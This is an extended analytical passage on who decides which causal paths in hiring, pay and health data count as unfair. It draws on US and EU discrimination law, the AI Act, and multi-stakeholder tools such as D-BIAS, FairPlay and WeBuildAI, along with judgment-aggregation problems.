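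The case also involved a disagreement about values. Suppose teachers describe Asian American pupils less warmly because of a stereotype, and Harvard's officers read the letters without bias. Race then affects admission through the letters and the personal rating. Burroughs held that Harvard was not responsible for bias in the letters. Someone could accept all her factual findings and still think that a university should not let a teacher's prejudice affect its decisions.

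The dispute between Card and Arcidiacono shows that two skilled economists can defend opposite treatments of one mediator for reasons that a judge finds respectable. They appeared for opposing sides, so their dispute cannot show how often independent experts would disagree.

### Tainted variables in pay cases

Lawyers and economists in pay discrimination cases call a variable tainted if the employer's own discrimination may have influenced it. Job grades and performance reviews are the usual examples. An employer typically wants to compare men and women in the same grade, while the employees suing reply that the employer kept women out of the higher grades.

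Suppose a company pays all senior staff $60,000 and all junior staff $40,000. It has made 60% of its men senior but only 30% of its women. Men therefore earn $52,000 on average and women $46,000, but this $6,000 gap disappears in an analysis that controls for grade.

Now suppose the men have somewhat better qualifications, and an impartial panel would have made 45% of the women senior. Women would then have earned $49,000 on average, so biased promotions account for $3,000 of the gap and qualifications for the other $3,000. Neither analysis gives this split. Controlling for grade treats every path through it as fair, including gender → grade → pay, which exists only because of the panel's bias. Leaving grade out treats them all as unfair, even the one that runs through qualifications (gender → qualifications → grade → pay).

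An analyst with good records could do better by controlling for the qualifications instead of the grade. But if the company decides who gets training, the qualifications may also reflect discrimination, and the same argument applies to them.

Promotion records may show whether a promotion panel promoted women less often than equally qualified men, but whether the company may reward a qualification that women had less opportunity to obtain before they joined is a question of values. Calling a variable "tainted" can blur this distinction, because people may use the word both for a grade that a biased panel awarded and for a degree that reflects inequality elsewhere. It would help if path-labelling tools had users specify which they mean.

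### Allowable variables in health research

Researchers on health disparities identify the fair pathways instead of the unfair ones. They decide which differences between patients can legitimately account for a gap in treatment or health, and call these differences allowable. They then compare groups as if they were alike in those respects and count the remaining gap as the disparity. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* starts from a definition by the US Institute of Medicine, under which a difference in the quality of care is not a disparity if it is due to patients' health status or clinical needs. This definition is in effect a fixed set of path labels, under which it is fair for a sicker patient to receive more treatment even if race is associated with who is sick.

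The choice of allowable variables can make a disparity larger as well as smaller. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* gives the example of high blood pressure. Black participants in studies are often younger than white ones, and younger adults are more likely to get their blood pressure under control. Suppose doctors achieve control in these proportions:

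| | Younger patients | Older patients | Share who are younger | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 50% | 30% | 56% |
| Black | 60% | 40% | 70% | 54% |

The overall gap is only 2 percentage points, but at each age it is 10. Someone who treats age as allowable compares patients of the same age and reports a 10-point gap. Leaving age out would hide the obstacles Black patients face, because they are younger. Two researchers could agree on every number in this table and still report different disparities, because their choice of variables helps define what they mean by "disparity".

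Adjusting for the hospital is more contentious than adjusting for age. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a study of emergency surgery that compared outcomes for Black and white patients. A disparity remained after adjusting for age and sex, but it became much smaller after also adjusting for the hospital and other patient characteristics. An analyst who considers the hospital allowable might conclude that doctors mostly treat similar patients alike. The researchers instead concluded that differences between hospitals are an important source of the disparity and that improving hospitals may be the way to reduce it.

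Both readings can be true, just as each of Berkeley's departments could treat women fairly while the university as a whole admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Which hospital a patient reaches is neither a health condition nor a clinical need, so under the Institute of Medicine's definition it should not excuse a gap. But a surgeon checking a single hospital for bias has good reason to compare only the patients treated there. The surgeon and a health minister could agree about every arrow in the graph and still label the hospital path differently, because only the minister can move money between hospitals.

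## What the law decides before any user does

A legislature or a court may already have decided whether a causal path is unfair, even where careful people disagree. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these attributes, and the person suing has to prove a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group, whatever the employer intended.

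The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, so the Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

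The schooling requirement can be drawn as the causal path race → schooling → job. The Court objected to the second arrow, the company's own rule, and did not have to decide whether the first was fair. D-BIAS users may instead judge the first arrow, as Ghai and Mueller did with working hours in the income data.

Ghai and Mueller equate a direct path with disparate treatment and an unfair indirect path with disparate impact, and Plečko and Bareinboim do much the same. These matches are roughly right, but a direct arrow in a graph shows only the effect that the listed mediators don't explain. When the hiring firm's table had no column for caring duties, part of the penalty on carers looked like a direct effect of gender. Disparate treatment can also follow an indirect path, as when an employer adopts a neutral-looking rule to keep women out.

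Disparate impact can also arise without any causal path. If race and schooling were associated only because they shared a historical cause, the power company's rule would have excluded just as many Black applicants. D-BIAS does not list back-door associations of this kind.

### The three steps of an impact case

Title VII, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, divides an impact case into three steps and assigns the burden of proof at each. Here they are for the firm that gives a point for every weekly hour:

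| Step | Who must prove it | Question about the hours path |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical disparity | The person suing | Does rewarding weekly hours cause the firm to hire a smaller share of women? |
| Business necessity | The employer | Do longer hours matter for this particular job? |
| Less discriminatory alternative | The person suing | Could the firm meet the same need in a way that excludes fewer women, and has it refused to? |

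At the first step, the person suing normally has to link the disparity to a particular practice. As a rule of thumb, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's. In Ghai and Mueller's synthetic hiring data, 15% of the women and 26% of the men got the job, so the women's rate was 58% of the men's. This figure combines all the paths, so it cannot show which practice is responsible. If the parts of a decision cannot be separated, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The firm's weighted sum is easy to separate into parts, but an employer with an opaque model might have to defend all its paths at once.

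The second step reverses the default in D-BIAS, where a path stays open unless the user acts on it. Once a plaintiff proves the disparity, the employer loses unless it can justify the practice. This is closer to what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint. The justification must also fit "the position in question". Long hours may matter for a site supervisor but hardly at all for a payroll clerk, so a firm that applies one set of labels to all its vacancies could be wrong about some of them.

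A path can pass the second step and fail the third. Suppose the firm rewards long hours because customers need someone in the evening. It could instead ask applicants whether they can work evenings. If that met the need equally well and disadvantaged women by 2 points instead of 5, the firm could lose if it refused to switch. An analyst cannot record in the business necessity set that a path is acceptable only until someone finds a better substitute.

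### Is a direct path always unfair?

Ghai and Mueller write that a direct path is "certainly unfair". Title VII comes close to this position, because an employer cannot defend against a claim of intentional discrimination by citing business necessity. But it allows an employer to hire by religion, sex or national origin where the attribute is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. This exception does not cover race or colour.

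*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) departs far from the assumption in D-BIAS. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and under 1% of men. The state said guards needed strength, but the Supreme Court replied that the state could test strength directly, and rejected the requirement. However, the Court let Alabama bar women from guard jobs involving close contact with prisoners in its violent maximum-security prisons for men. It therefore rejected the indirect path, sex → height and weight → job, and accepted the direct one, sex → job.

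Affirmative action is a second exception. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court allowed a county agency to count a woman's sex in her favour when it promoted her under a plan to correct an imbalance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its guidelines on such plans in the summer of 2026 (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers*, 2026). Former EEOC officials quoted by FindLaw point out that the Supreme Court has not overturned *Johnson*, but that employers who adopt a plan run more risk without the guidelines.

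Ghai and Mueller were writing about fairness, and someone can think Alabama's rule was unfair even though it was lawful. Their assumption is a sensible default for software, but as a statement of American law it is too broad for sex and nearly right for race.

### Correcting the data by gender

Even when an employer has good reason to call a causal path unfair, some ways of blocking it may be unlawful. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. The city could not have considered any Black candidate for the posts then vacant, and it threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exams sued the city.

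In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that the city had acted because of race, and that an employer may do so to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The disparity alone, which is the first of the three steps, was far from enough. The exams were job-related, and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative. One witness had suggested combining the written and oral scores differently, but the city could not show that this would identify qualified officers equally well.

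A separate provision of Title VII forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to set different pass marks, by race or sex. Chiappa and Gillam's correction gives a woman 5 points more than a man with the same record. If a court treated the firm's score as an employment-related test, adding those points would break the rule, however good the reason for rejecting the hours path.

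Employers have more freedom before anyone takes the test. The Court said in *Ricci* that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, at the design stage, how to give everyone a fair opportunity. The firm could decide before advertising a job to award 2 points for each year of experience and nothing else. That formula would leave the same average gap of 4 points as a correction that closes the hours and direct paths, but it would apply to everybody. However, the firm could no longer reward anyone for hours, including men competing with other men.

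D-BIAS falls between these two cases. It gives people in the old records simulated hours, but does not adjust any new applicant's score by gender. That looks like test design, although a user who edits the graph until the gap is small enough is paying attention to each group's results. *Ricci* does not settle whether this is lawful. Leaving new applicants' scores unadjusted makes D-BIAS legally safer here, but also limits what it can do for them.

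### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), this liability forces employers and others to rebalance outcomes by race, which violates equal treatment. Under the order, federal agencies must give enforcement a low priority and the attorney general must examine whether federal law overrides state rules, according to the National Association of Realtors. A president cannot repeal a statute, so the three steps remain in Title VII.

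The agencies responded quickly. The EEOC decided to stop enforcing the ban on disparate impact, according to a letter from Congressman Bobby Scott to its chair. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The law firm Ogletree lists the Interior, Transportation and Agriculture departments among those that followed. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). These rules matter to anyone labelling causal paths for a school or a hospital, though they do not govern ordinary private hiring.

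For employers, the most important document is an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It keeps the three steps but changes what each side has to prove:

- The person suing must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
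- The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- The person suing must prove that an alternative would have less impact and serve that purpose equally well.

On this reading, the hiring firm could defend the hours path by saying that longer hours are convenient. It might not even need that defence, because it could argue that an outside factor, women's childcare, caused the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that a neutral change made to alter the racial balance is itself intentional discrimination. An operator who followed the opinion would therefore find it safer to call an indirect path from race fair than unfair, which puts strong pressure towards one answer on a tool meant to record the user's own judgement.

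The opinion does not bind the courts. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited claims under the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. It also cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), which gave members of majority groups the same protection under Title VII as everyone else. But *Callais* was about voting districts and *Ames* about disparate treatment, so neither decided what an employer must prove in a disparate impact case. Until the Supreme Court decides that question, a firm that relies on the weaker standard takes a legal risk.

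In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance concerned the path from race through criminal records, which earlier sections discussed in connection with bail. The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the 80% rule, may be rescinded next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

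Workers can still sue under Title VII without the government's help. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these lawsuits remain one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Burrows says the test for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

Some states have added their own rules. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The Illinois legislature has therefore already labelled one version of the path race → postcode → hiring as unfair.

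### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination has a narrow exception for genuine occupational requirements. Unlike Title VII, EU law lets member states extend that exception to race, so that a director can, for example, cast a Black actor to play a Black historical figure.

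The hours path resembles a case the Court of Justice decided in 1986. Bilka, a German department store, excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme, and the exclusion affected far more women than men. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that the store had to show both that it had a real business need and that excluding part-timers was an appropriate and necessary way to meet it. The hiring firm would face similar questions about evening work. Its defence would also have to address alternatives, because a measure is hardly necessary if a milder one would do. In the United States, the person suing has to show that there is a suitable alternative.

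Pay differences based on experience are easier to justify. In *Cadman* (2006), the Court of Justice held that an employer does not normally need a special justification for paying more for length of service, unless a worker raises serious doubts about whether it improves performance in that job. Both cases concern pay and benefits, so applying them to hiring requires some caution. But they suggest different starting points for two paths that look identical in a causal graph.

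Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that no program can apply this test by itself. They reviewed European case law and found no fixed rules about whom to compare, how large a disparity must be or what evidence proves it. Judges have sometimes relied on statistics and sometimes on common sense. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice doubted that this gap was large enough, but added that a smaller gap might count if it persisted for years. Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is deliberate and that a programmer who picked a threshold would be taking over a decision that belongs to judges.

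They still support using statistics, and propose that companies routinely report a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups within categories such as job type, so that courts have consistent evidence to interpret. Somebody still has to choose the categories. At Berkeley, comparing men and women within departments would set aside the department path, which would in effect label that path fair without anyone explicitly saying so.

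Their argument is strong against a tool that labels paths automatically, and weaker against D-BIAS, which leaves the labels to a person. But that person usually chooses the labels in advance with nobody there to argue for the applicants, whereas a court hears both sides about a particular job after a dispute has arisen.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Article 10 requires providers to examine these systems' data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take suitable measures against them. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping the system.

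These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them from August 2026. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. For hiring, credit and the other uses on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Other high-risk systems have until 2028. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). EU privacy law protects data on race especially strictly, so this change could help an analyst who needs such data to draw a causal path from race.

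Neither article lists unfair paths. Article 10 refers to existing discrimination law, so a provider that examines its data still has to decide whether a court would accept the hours path. Article 14 concerns people who supervise a system in use. A recruiter who can override a low score may never learn that someone labelled the hours path fair a year earlier, when the provider prepared the data.

### What remains for the operator

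Four of the eight combinations of labels in the hiring example accept the direct penalty for being a woman. Both American and European law rule these out unless being a man is a genuine requirement of the job. In the other four, the operator can label hours and experience as fair or unfair, but labeling a path fair amounts to predicting that the employer could justify it, for example by showing that long hours are necessary for the job.

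An operator can be stricter than the law. A firm may decide that rewarding experience is unfair even though a court would allow it, and stop counting experience for all applicants. It has much less freedom to keep experience in the formula and give women extra points to compensate. European law permits some positive action, but it does not generally let an employer prefer a less qualified woman to a better qualified man.

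The operator also makes many of the choices that come before anyone labels a pathway fair or unfair, such as which mediators to put in the graph and whether a missing arrow reflects a fact or a gap in the records. A court may review those choices, but only if somebody sues, and a rejected applicant will rarely know that the firm drew a graph.

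## Letting several stakeholders decide together

A firm can have people with different interests make the operator's choices together, so that someone questions those choices before a lawsuit. *FairPlay*, the multi-user version of D-BIAS, uses a game in which five players take turns changing the strength of edges in a shared causal graph until they all accept the result.

### How FairPlay works

The players fill a programming job using the synthetic hiring data from D-BIAS. They play a hiring agency, the employer, a manager, the coworkers and a union representative. Each role has a list of preferred applicants. The manager's list includes men, white people and graduates of elite colleges, while the employer and the union representative care equally about men and women.

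On their turn, players strengthen or weaken edges and press "Apply". FairPlay then simulates new records with the D-BIAS method and shows which applicants get the job. A player's score rises when more applicants on their list get the job. After each round, everybody sees the scores and says whether to stop. If one player wants to continue, all five play another round.

FairPlay's users don't have to say whether a path is fair. A manager who weakens an edge because it leaves fewer jobs for men makes the same change as a union representative who weakens it because they think it is discriminatory. This is deliberate, because FairPlay treats fairness as a matter of its users' preferences and compares the game to a parliament whose members bargain without a fixed formula. Under Title VII, however, an employer may not treat a manager's preference for men as just another interest to accommodate.

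### What four groups agreed on

The developers ran the game with four groups of five people. All four started from the same corrected graph, and all four reached agreement:

| | Rounds | Accuracy | Individual bias | "Parity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | – | 0.76 | 22.11 | 35.96 |
| Group 1 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 47.45 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 3.21 | 45.90 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 0.63 | 1.73 | 45.86 |
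| Group 4 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 47.69 |

Afterwards, participants gave an average of 3.7 out of 5 to the statement that the activities had led to a fairer system. The figures in the table only weakly support that view.

FairPlay's developers describe the lower accuracy as a deliberate trade-off for fairness, but the players never saw the accuracy, because the developers had hidden it to keep the screen simple. In the D-BIAS version of these data, at most 26% of either gender got the job, so a model that rejected everybody would be right at least 74% of the time. If FairPlay's copy has similar rates, every group agreed on data that produced a less accurate model than that.

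The parity column is harder to interpret. D-BIAS reports a parity difference, the gap between two groups' outcome rates, and treats a lower figure as better. FairPlay's parity figure rose by 10 to 12 points, which FairPlay calls an improvement because it treats higher values as better, but it gives no formula. If the figure is a gap, as in D-BIAS, all four groups made the data less equal. It is probably not the gender gap, because it started at 36 points, while the gender gap in the D-BIAS data was about 11 points before any changes. Until we know what the figure measures, the rise is not evidence that the groups made hiring fairer. The fall in individual bias is also weak evidence, because it is partly a product of the simulation, as in D-BIAS.

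The groups' final graphs had much in common. Players sharply weakened most edges in the first round, especially those leading from age, race and gender. Some did so on principle and paid little attention to their scores, while others tried different settings until their preferred applicants did well. But the final edge strengths differed from group to group, so an applicant's chances could depend on which five people had played. In three of the four groups, applicants with little work experience did badly, although at least one player had wanted to help them.

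### What their agreement shows

The agreement shows that five volunteers were willing to stop negotiating. The first three groups were students and employees from a university computer science department, who played roles with preferences that the developers had written. The fourth group's members had experience of their roles and chose their own preferences, but they too had no job or money at stake. FairPlay's developers acknowledge that real stakeholders might compromise less.

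None of the five roles was an applicant. The union representative comes closest, but a union mainly represents people who already have jobs. In the first three groups, the employer, the manager and the coworkers all preferred experienced applicants. Someone applying for a first job would have had reason to object to what they agreed on.

Agreement can be good evidence on a question of fact. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each person is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. FairPlay's players watch one another's moves, so they don't judge independently, and they are pursuing scores. They also cannot add an arrow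 to the graph, so they cannot include a missing effect even if they all agree it exists.

On a question of values, agreement also matters because it means people have accepted the terms they will live under. This acceptance means little unless they could have refused. A unanimity rule therefore needs a default for when talks fail. If the firm keeps using its original data until everyone agrees, a manager who likes those data can delay any change by continually asking for more talks. If the firm must close any disputed path until everyone agrees to keep it, the same rule gives the union representative the advantage.

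### Negotiating a fairness measure

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, gave the decision to the kind of people who were missing from FairPlay. Their 18 participants had no background in AI and stood for people whom a bank's credit model might turn down. Each first spent an hour alone with a researcher, exploring eight fairness measures and ranking their top three. The researchers then formed three teams of six, spreading people with similar preferences across the teams, and asked each team for a choice that all its members could approve. (One person missed the team session.)

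The first team eliminated unpopular measures by majority vote until it was split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Conditional statistical parity compares, say, men and women who have the same type of job or the same credit history. Counterfactual fairness is the what-if test that changes only a person's gender. The team agreed to use conditional statistical parity generally and counterfactual fairness when somebody complained.

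In the second team, everyone explained their ranking, but nobody changed their mind. A vote then failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The team resolved the deadlock by combining three measures. Two members dominated the third team's debate, and that team chose the same two measures as the first team but in the opposite order of priority.

A points system would have given a different result. With 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, conditional statistical parity scores 36, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet all three teams kept counterfactual fairness, and only one kept consistency, which measures whether similar people get similar ratings. One member of the first team had argued that consistency was too hard to explain. That is a sensible reason to drop a measure, but a points system would not have accounted for it.

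The two sides may also have disagreed less than they thought. Both measures leave the path gender → job → credit rating open (the first does so when it compares people with the same type of job), so the first team's compromise did not address it. One participant had raised this problem when working alone, arguing that it was unfair to compare people with similar credit history and employment because age could affect both. The compromise that ended the second team's deadlock came from the same participant and included the measure they had criticised.

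Agreeing on measures also did not settle how large a gap to tolerate. When asked individually, participants gave limits between 0 and 30 percentage points for a gap between two groups. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* points out that earlier tools of this kind were designed on the assumption that users understood the measures. Luo and colleagues found in their 2026 study that some people assessing a credit model alone preferred to design their own measures. A team that can only choose from a menu of measures may combine several because no single one expresses what its members mean.

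### Models that vote for people

Negotiation takes hours, so a group cannot repeat it for every decision. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) instead modelled each participant's views and combined the models' votes. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Its staff had to decide which charity should get each donation, weighing need against driving distance.

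Over a year, staff, volunteers, donors and people from the charities compared pairs of possible recipients, and many also wrote explicit scoring rules. Those who finished their rules then chose whichever model represented them better, the one built from their comparisons or the one built from their rules. For each donation, all 23 models rank the charities, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda count. With three charities, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b wins.

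In *WeBuildAI*, all but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the non-profit's staff, 24% to the charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With only three staff members and eight charity representatives, a staff member's model counted about five times as much as a charity representative's. Participants justified the staff's larger share by saying that staff knew the whole operation. The same argument would give an employer the largest share of the votes on whether to reward long hours, where it has the most to gain. Weighting votes by tested understanding, as the FairAware researchers suggest, would avoid that particular problem.

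Unlike FairPlay's developers, Lee and colleagues could compare their result with a practical standard, the choices staff had actually made. They ran the voting models on 1,760 past donations. The models' choices reduced inequality in the distribution of donations among charities from 68 to 42 on an index from 0 to 100, sent food to poorer areas, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that voting caused the improvement. Staff had often chosen whichever charity came to mind on a busy day, so one person's model, applied consistently, might also have improved on their choices.

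The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the charities spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the non-profit had no contact details for them. An employer could give similar reasons for leaving out future applicants.

The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member favoured poorer areas when writing rules but gave more weight to travel time when comparing particular charities. Similarly, a recruiter might call the hours path unfair in principle but still prefer an applicant who works 40 hours to one who works 35. A group should decide in advance which answer counts as the recruiter's vote.

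### Who loses when votes are combined

A rule for combining votes is used repeatedly, so the same people may lose every time. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, studied this problem with the models of 19 participants from the food project. Their standard is proportionality, which means that a group with 20% of the voters, for example, should agree with the final ranking on at least 20% of all pairs of options.

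Baharav and colleagues compared five rules and found that the choice hardly mattered with the original models. Under every rule, even the participant who fared worst agreed with roughly 58% of the pairwise rankings. The researchers then created more conflict by keeping only the two factors on which opinions were most spread out. The worst-off participant's agreement fell to about 9% under the Borda count and 10% under a plain average of the models, but only to 30% under a variant of Borda that reduces people's voting power each time they get their way. The food project's success is therefore weak evidence about groups that are deeply divided, as a firm and its rejected applicants may be.

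The variant that gives people who lose one vote more influence over later ones suits donations better than path labels. A volunteer who loses today can reasonably have more influence over tomorrow's delivery. But losing the vote on the hours path is no reason to give a union representative more say over whether the experience path is fair.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Labels are easier to challenge if the group also votes on its reasons, but the votes may then conflict. Suppose that a firm and its staff adopt a rule: the hours path is unfair if the difference in hours reflects unequal care duties and long hours are unnecessary for the job. Three people vote:

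| | Does the difference reflect unequal care duties? | Are long hours unnecessary? | Is the path unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union representative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | Yes | No | No |
| Coworker | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept both conditions of a rule but reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each person applies the rule correctly. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) illustrates it with a court in which most judges find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most find the defendant not liable. If three people answered the two questions by tossing coins, the paradox would occur 6 times in 64, or about 9%. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes its practical importance as unclear.

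*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes two basic ways to avoid the contradiction. The group can vote on the two conditions and infer the label from the results (the premise-based procedure), which makes the path unfair here, or it can vote only on the label (the conclusion-based procedure), which makes the path fair. If the group also accepts the experience path and rejects the direct one, the woman in the hiring example gets the job only under the premise-based procedure.

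The premise-based procedure can impose a label that most members reject, since *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) notes that only a minority draws the final inference, in this case the union representative. The conclusion-based procedure leaves the group without an agreed reason for its label. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) suggests that agreement on the conclusion may be enough in law. It would not satisfy an applicant who asks why the firm rewards long hours, because the manager and the coworker would give different answers and a majority rejects each of them.

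The group should choose the procedure before anyone votes, because the choice favours one side. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) observes that whenever such a two-part test is met under the conclusion-based procedure, it is also met under the premise-based one. The premise-based procedure therefore labels at least as many paths unfair. If the rule said "or" instead of "and", it would label at most as many.

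Requiring a larger majority would also prevent the contradiction. If four out of five people must accept each condition, at least three must accept both, so most of the group will agree with the label. But many votes will fail to reach four, and the group will again need a default.

The best response in this case is to look for more evidence before voting again, because the first condition is a question of fact and settling it either way removes the contradiction. If records show that women at the firm work shorter hours because of caring duties, the coworker should join the union representative, and a majority will call the path unfair. If they show that caring duties do not explain the difference, all three should call it fair.

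Evidence is less likely to settle disagreement about the second condition. The manager and the coworker might agree that customers call in the evening and that a second part-time employee could answer them, but still disagree about whether the firm should have to pay for one.

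## Arguments over who should have the authority

Whether a group votes on which causal paths are unfair or a firm leaves the decision to one person, the choice of who decides needs a justification. Some writers would give the decision to the tool's operator, others to the people it affects or to public bodies, and others would let a moral theory settle it. Each proposal sounds reasonable in general, so it helps to test them all on one path, from gender through hours worked to pay.

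Suppose a firm pays $30 an hour to anyone who works at least 38 hours a week and $28 an hour to everyone else. A man who works 40 hours earns $1,200 a week, and a woman who works 35 hours earns $980. Of the $220 gap, $150 is 5 hours' pay at the higher rate, and $70 is the $2 less she earns for each of her 35 hours. A man who worked 35 hours would also earn $980, so the difference in hours causes the whole gap. As in the earlier variant with caring duties, women's larger share of the caring explains 4 of the 5 hours.

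### The operator or a domain expert

Ghai and Mueller would let the tool's user decide which causal pathways are unfair. They think fairness depends too much on context for a fully automatic method to achieve it, and that a human expert can determine what it means in a particular setting. *Tackling Algorithmic Bias using Human-In-The-Loop AI*, an early summary of Ghai's thesis, adds that people, unlike algorithms, can tell desirable biases from undesirable ones "even for unseen situations". The user is also a named person whom others can ask to explain a deletion.

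The firm's payroll manager might know that staff on 35 hours serve as many clients as staff on 40, or that every short shift costs the firm an extra handover. Either fact would affect whether the $70 is fair, but neither is in the data. A user who didn't know these facts would see only an arrow from hours to pay.

Knowing how a field works is different from knowing what is fair in it. Ghai and Mueller attribute their opposite verdicts on the two arrows of the hours path in the income data to "domain knowledge". Knowledge of the labour market can show how strongly hours affect pay, but whether that effect is desirable is a moral question. Calling the answer "domain knowledge" makes it sound like a finding. The early thesis summary goes further and has the decision-maker edit the graph according to "institutional goals" as well. For a firm, these may include a low wage bill, which has nothing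 to do with expertise.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is an expert on moral questions. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who is used to moral argument, has clear concepts and has time to gather the facts should reach sound conclusions more often than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) and found that the order of a set of moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. This doesn't refute Singer, because experts can be better than average and still have biases, but it is a reason to want evidence of someone's expertise. That evidence is hard to get, because nobody can check a person's record of labelling pathways fair or unfair the way they can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather.

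Even a reliable moral expert might lack the right to decide. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being correct does not by itself entitle a person to rule others. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but still needs the patient's consent. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people who take a moral conclusion on trust may know that it is true without understanding why. If the firm defers to an expert in this way, it cannot explain to the woman on $980 why her pay is fair.

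Defenders of the domain expert can reply that professional knowledge often mixes facts and values. A nurse who says that a patient needs a bed is describing the patient's condition and saying what ought to happen. If the payroll manager reports that staff on 35 hours do the same work as staff on 40, most people will need little further argument to reject the lower rate. This is a good reason to consult the expert, but a weaker reason to give the expert the final decision, because professionals can mistake their habits for facts. In a trade where everyone works late, managers may sincerely report that people who leave at five are less committed.

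The argument from accountability depends on who can demand an explanation. If the operator answers only to the firm, and the firm saves money through the lower rate, there may be nobody who has both a reason to object and the standing to ask for one. It is also unclear how much of a causal path one firm should answer for. This firm set the $28 rate but did not decide who looks after the children. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) points out that a single organization may not be liable for discrimination along an entire path.

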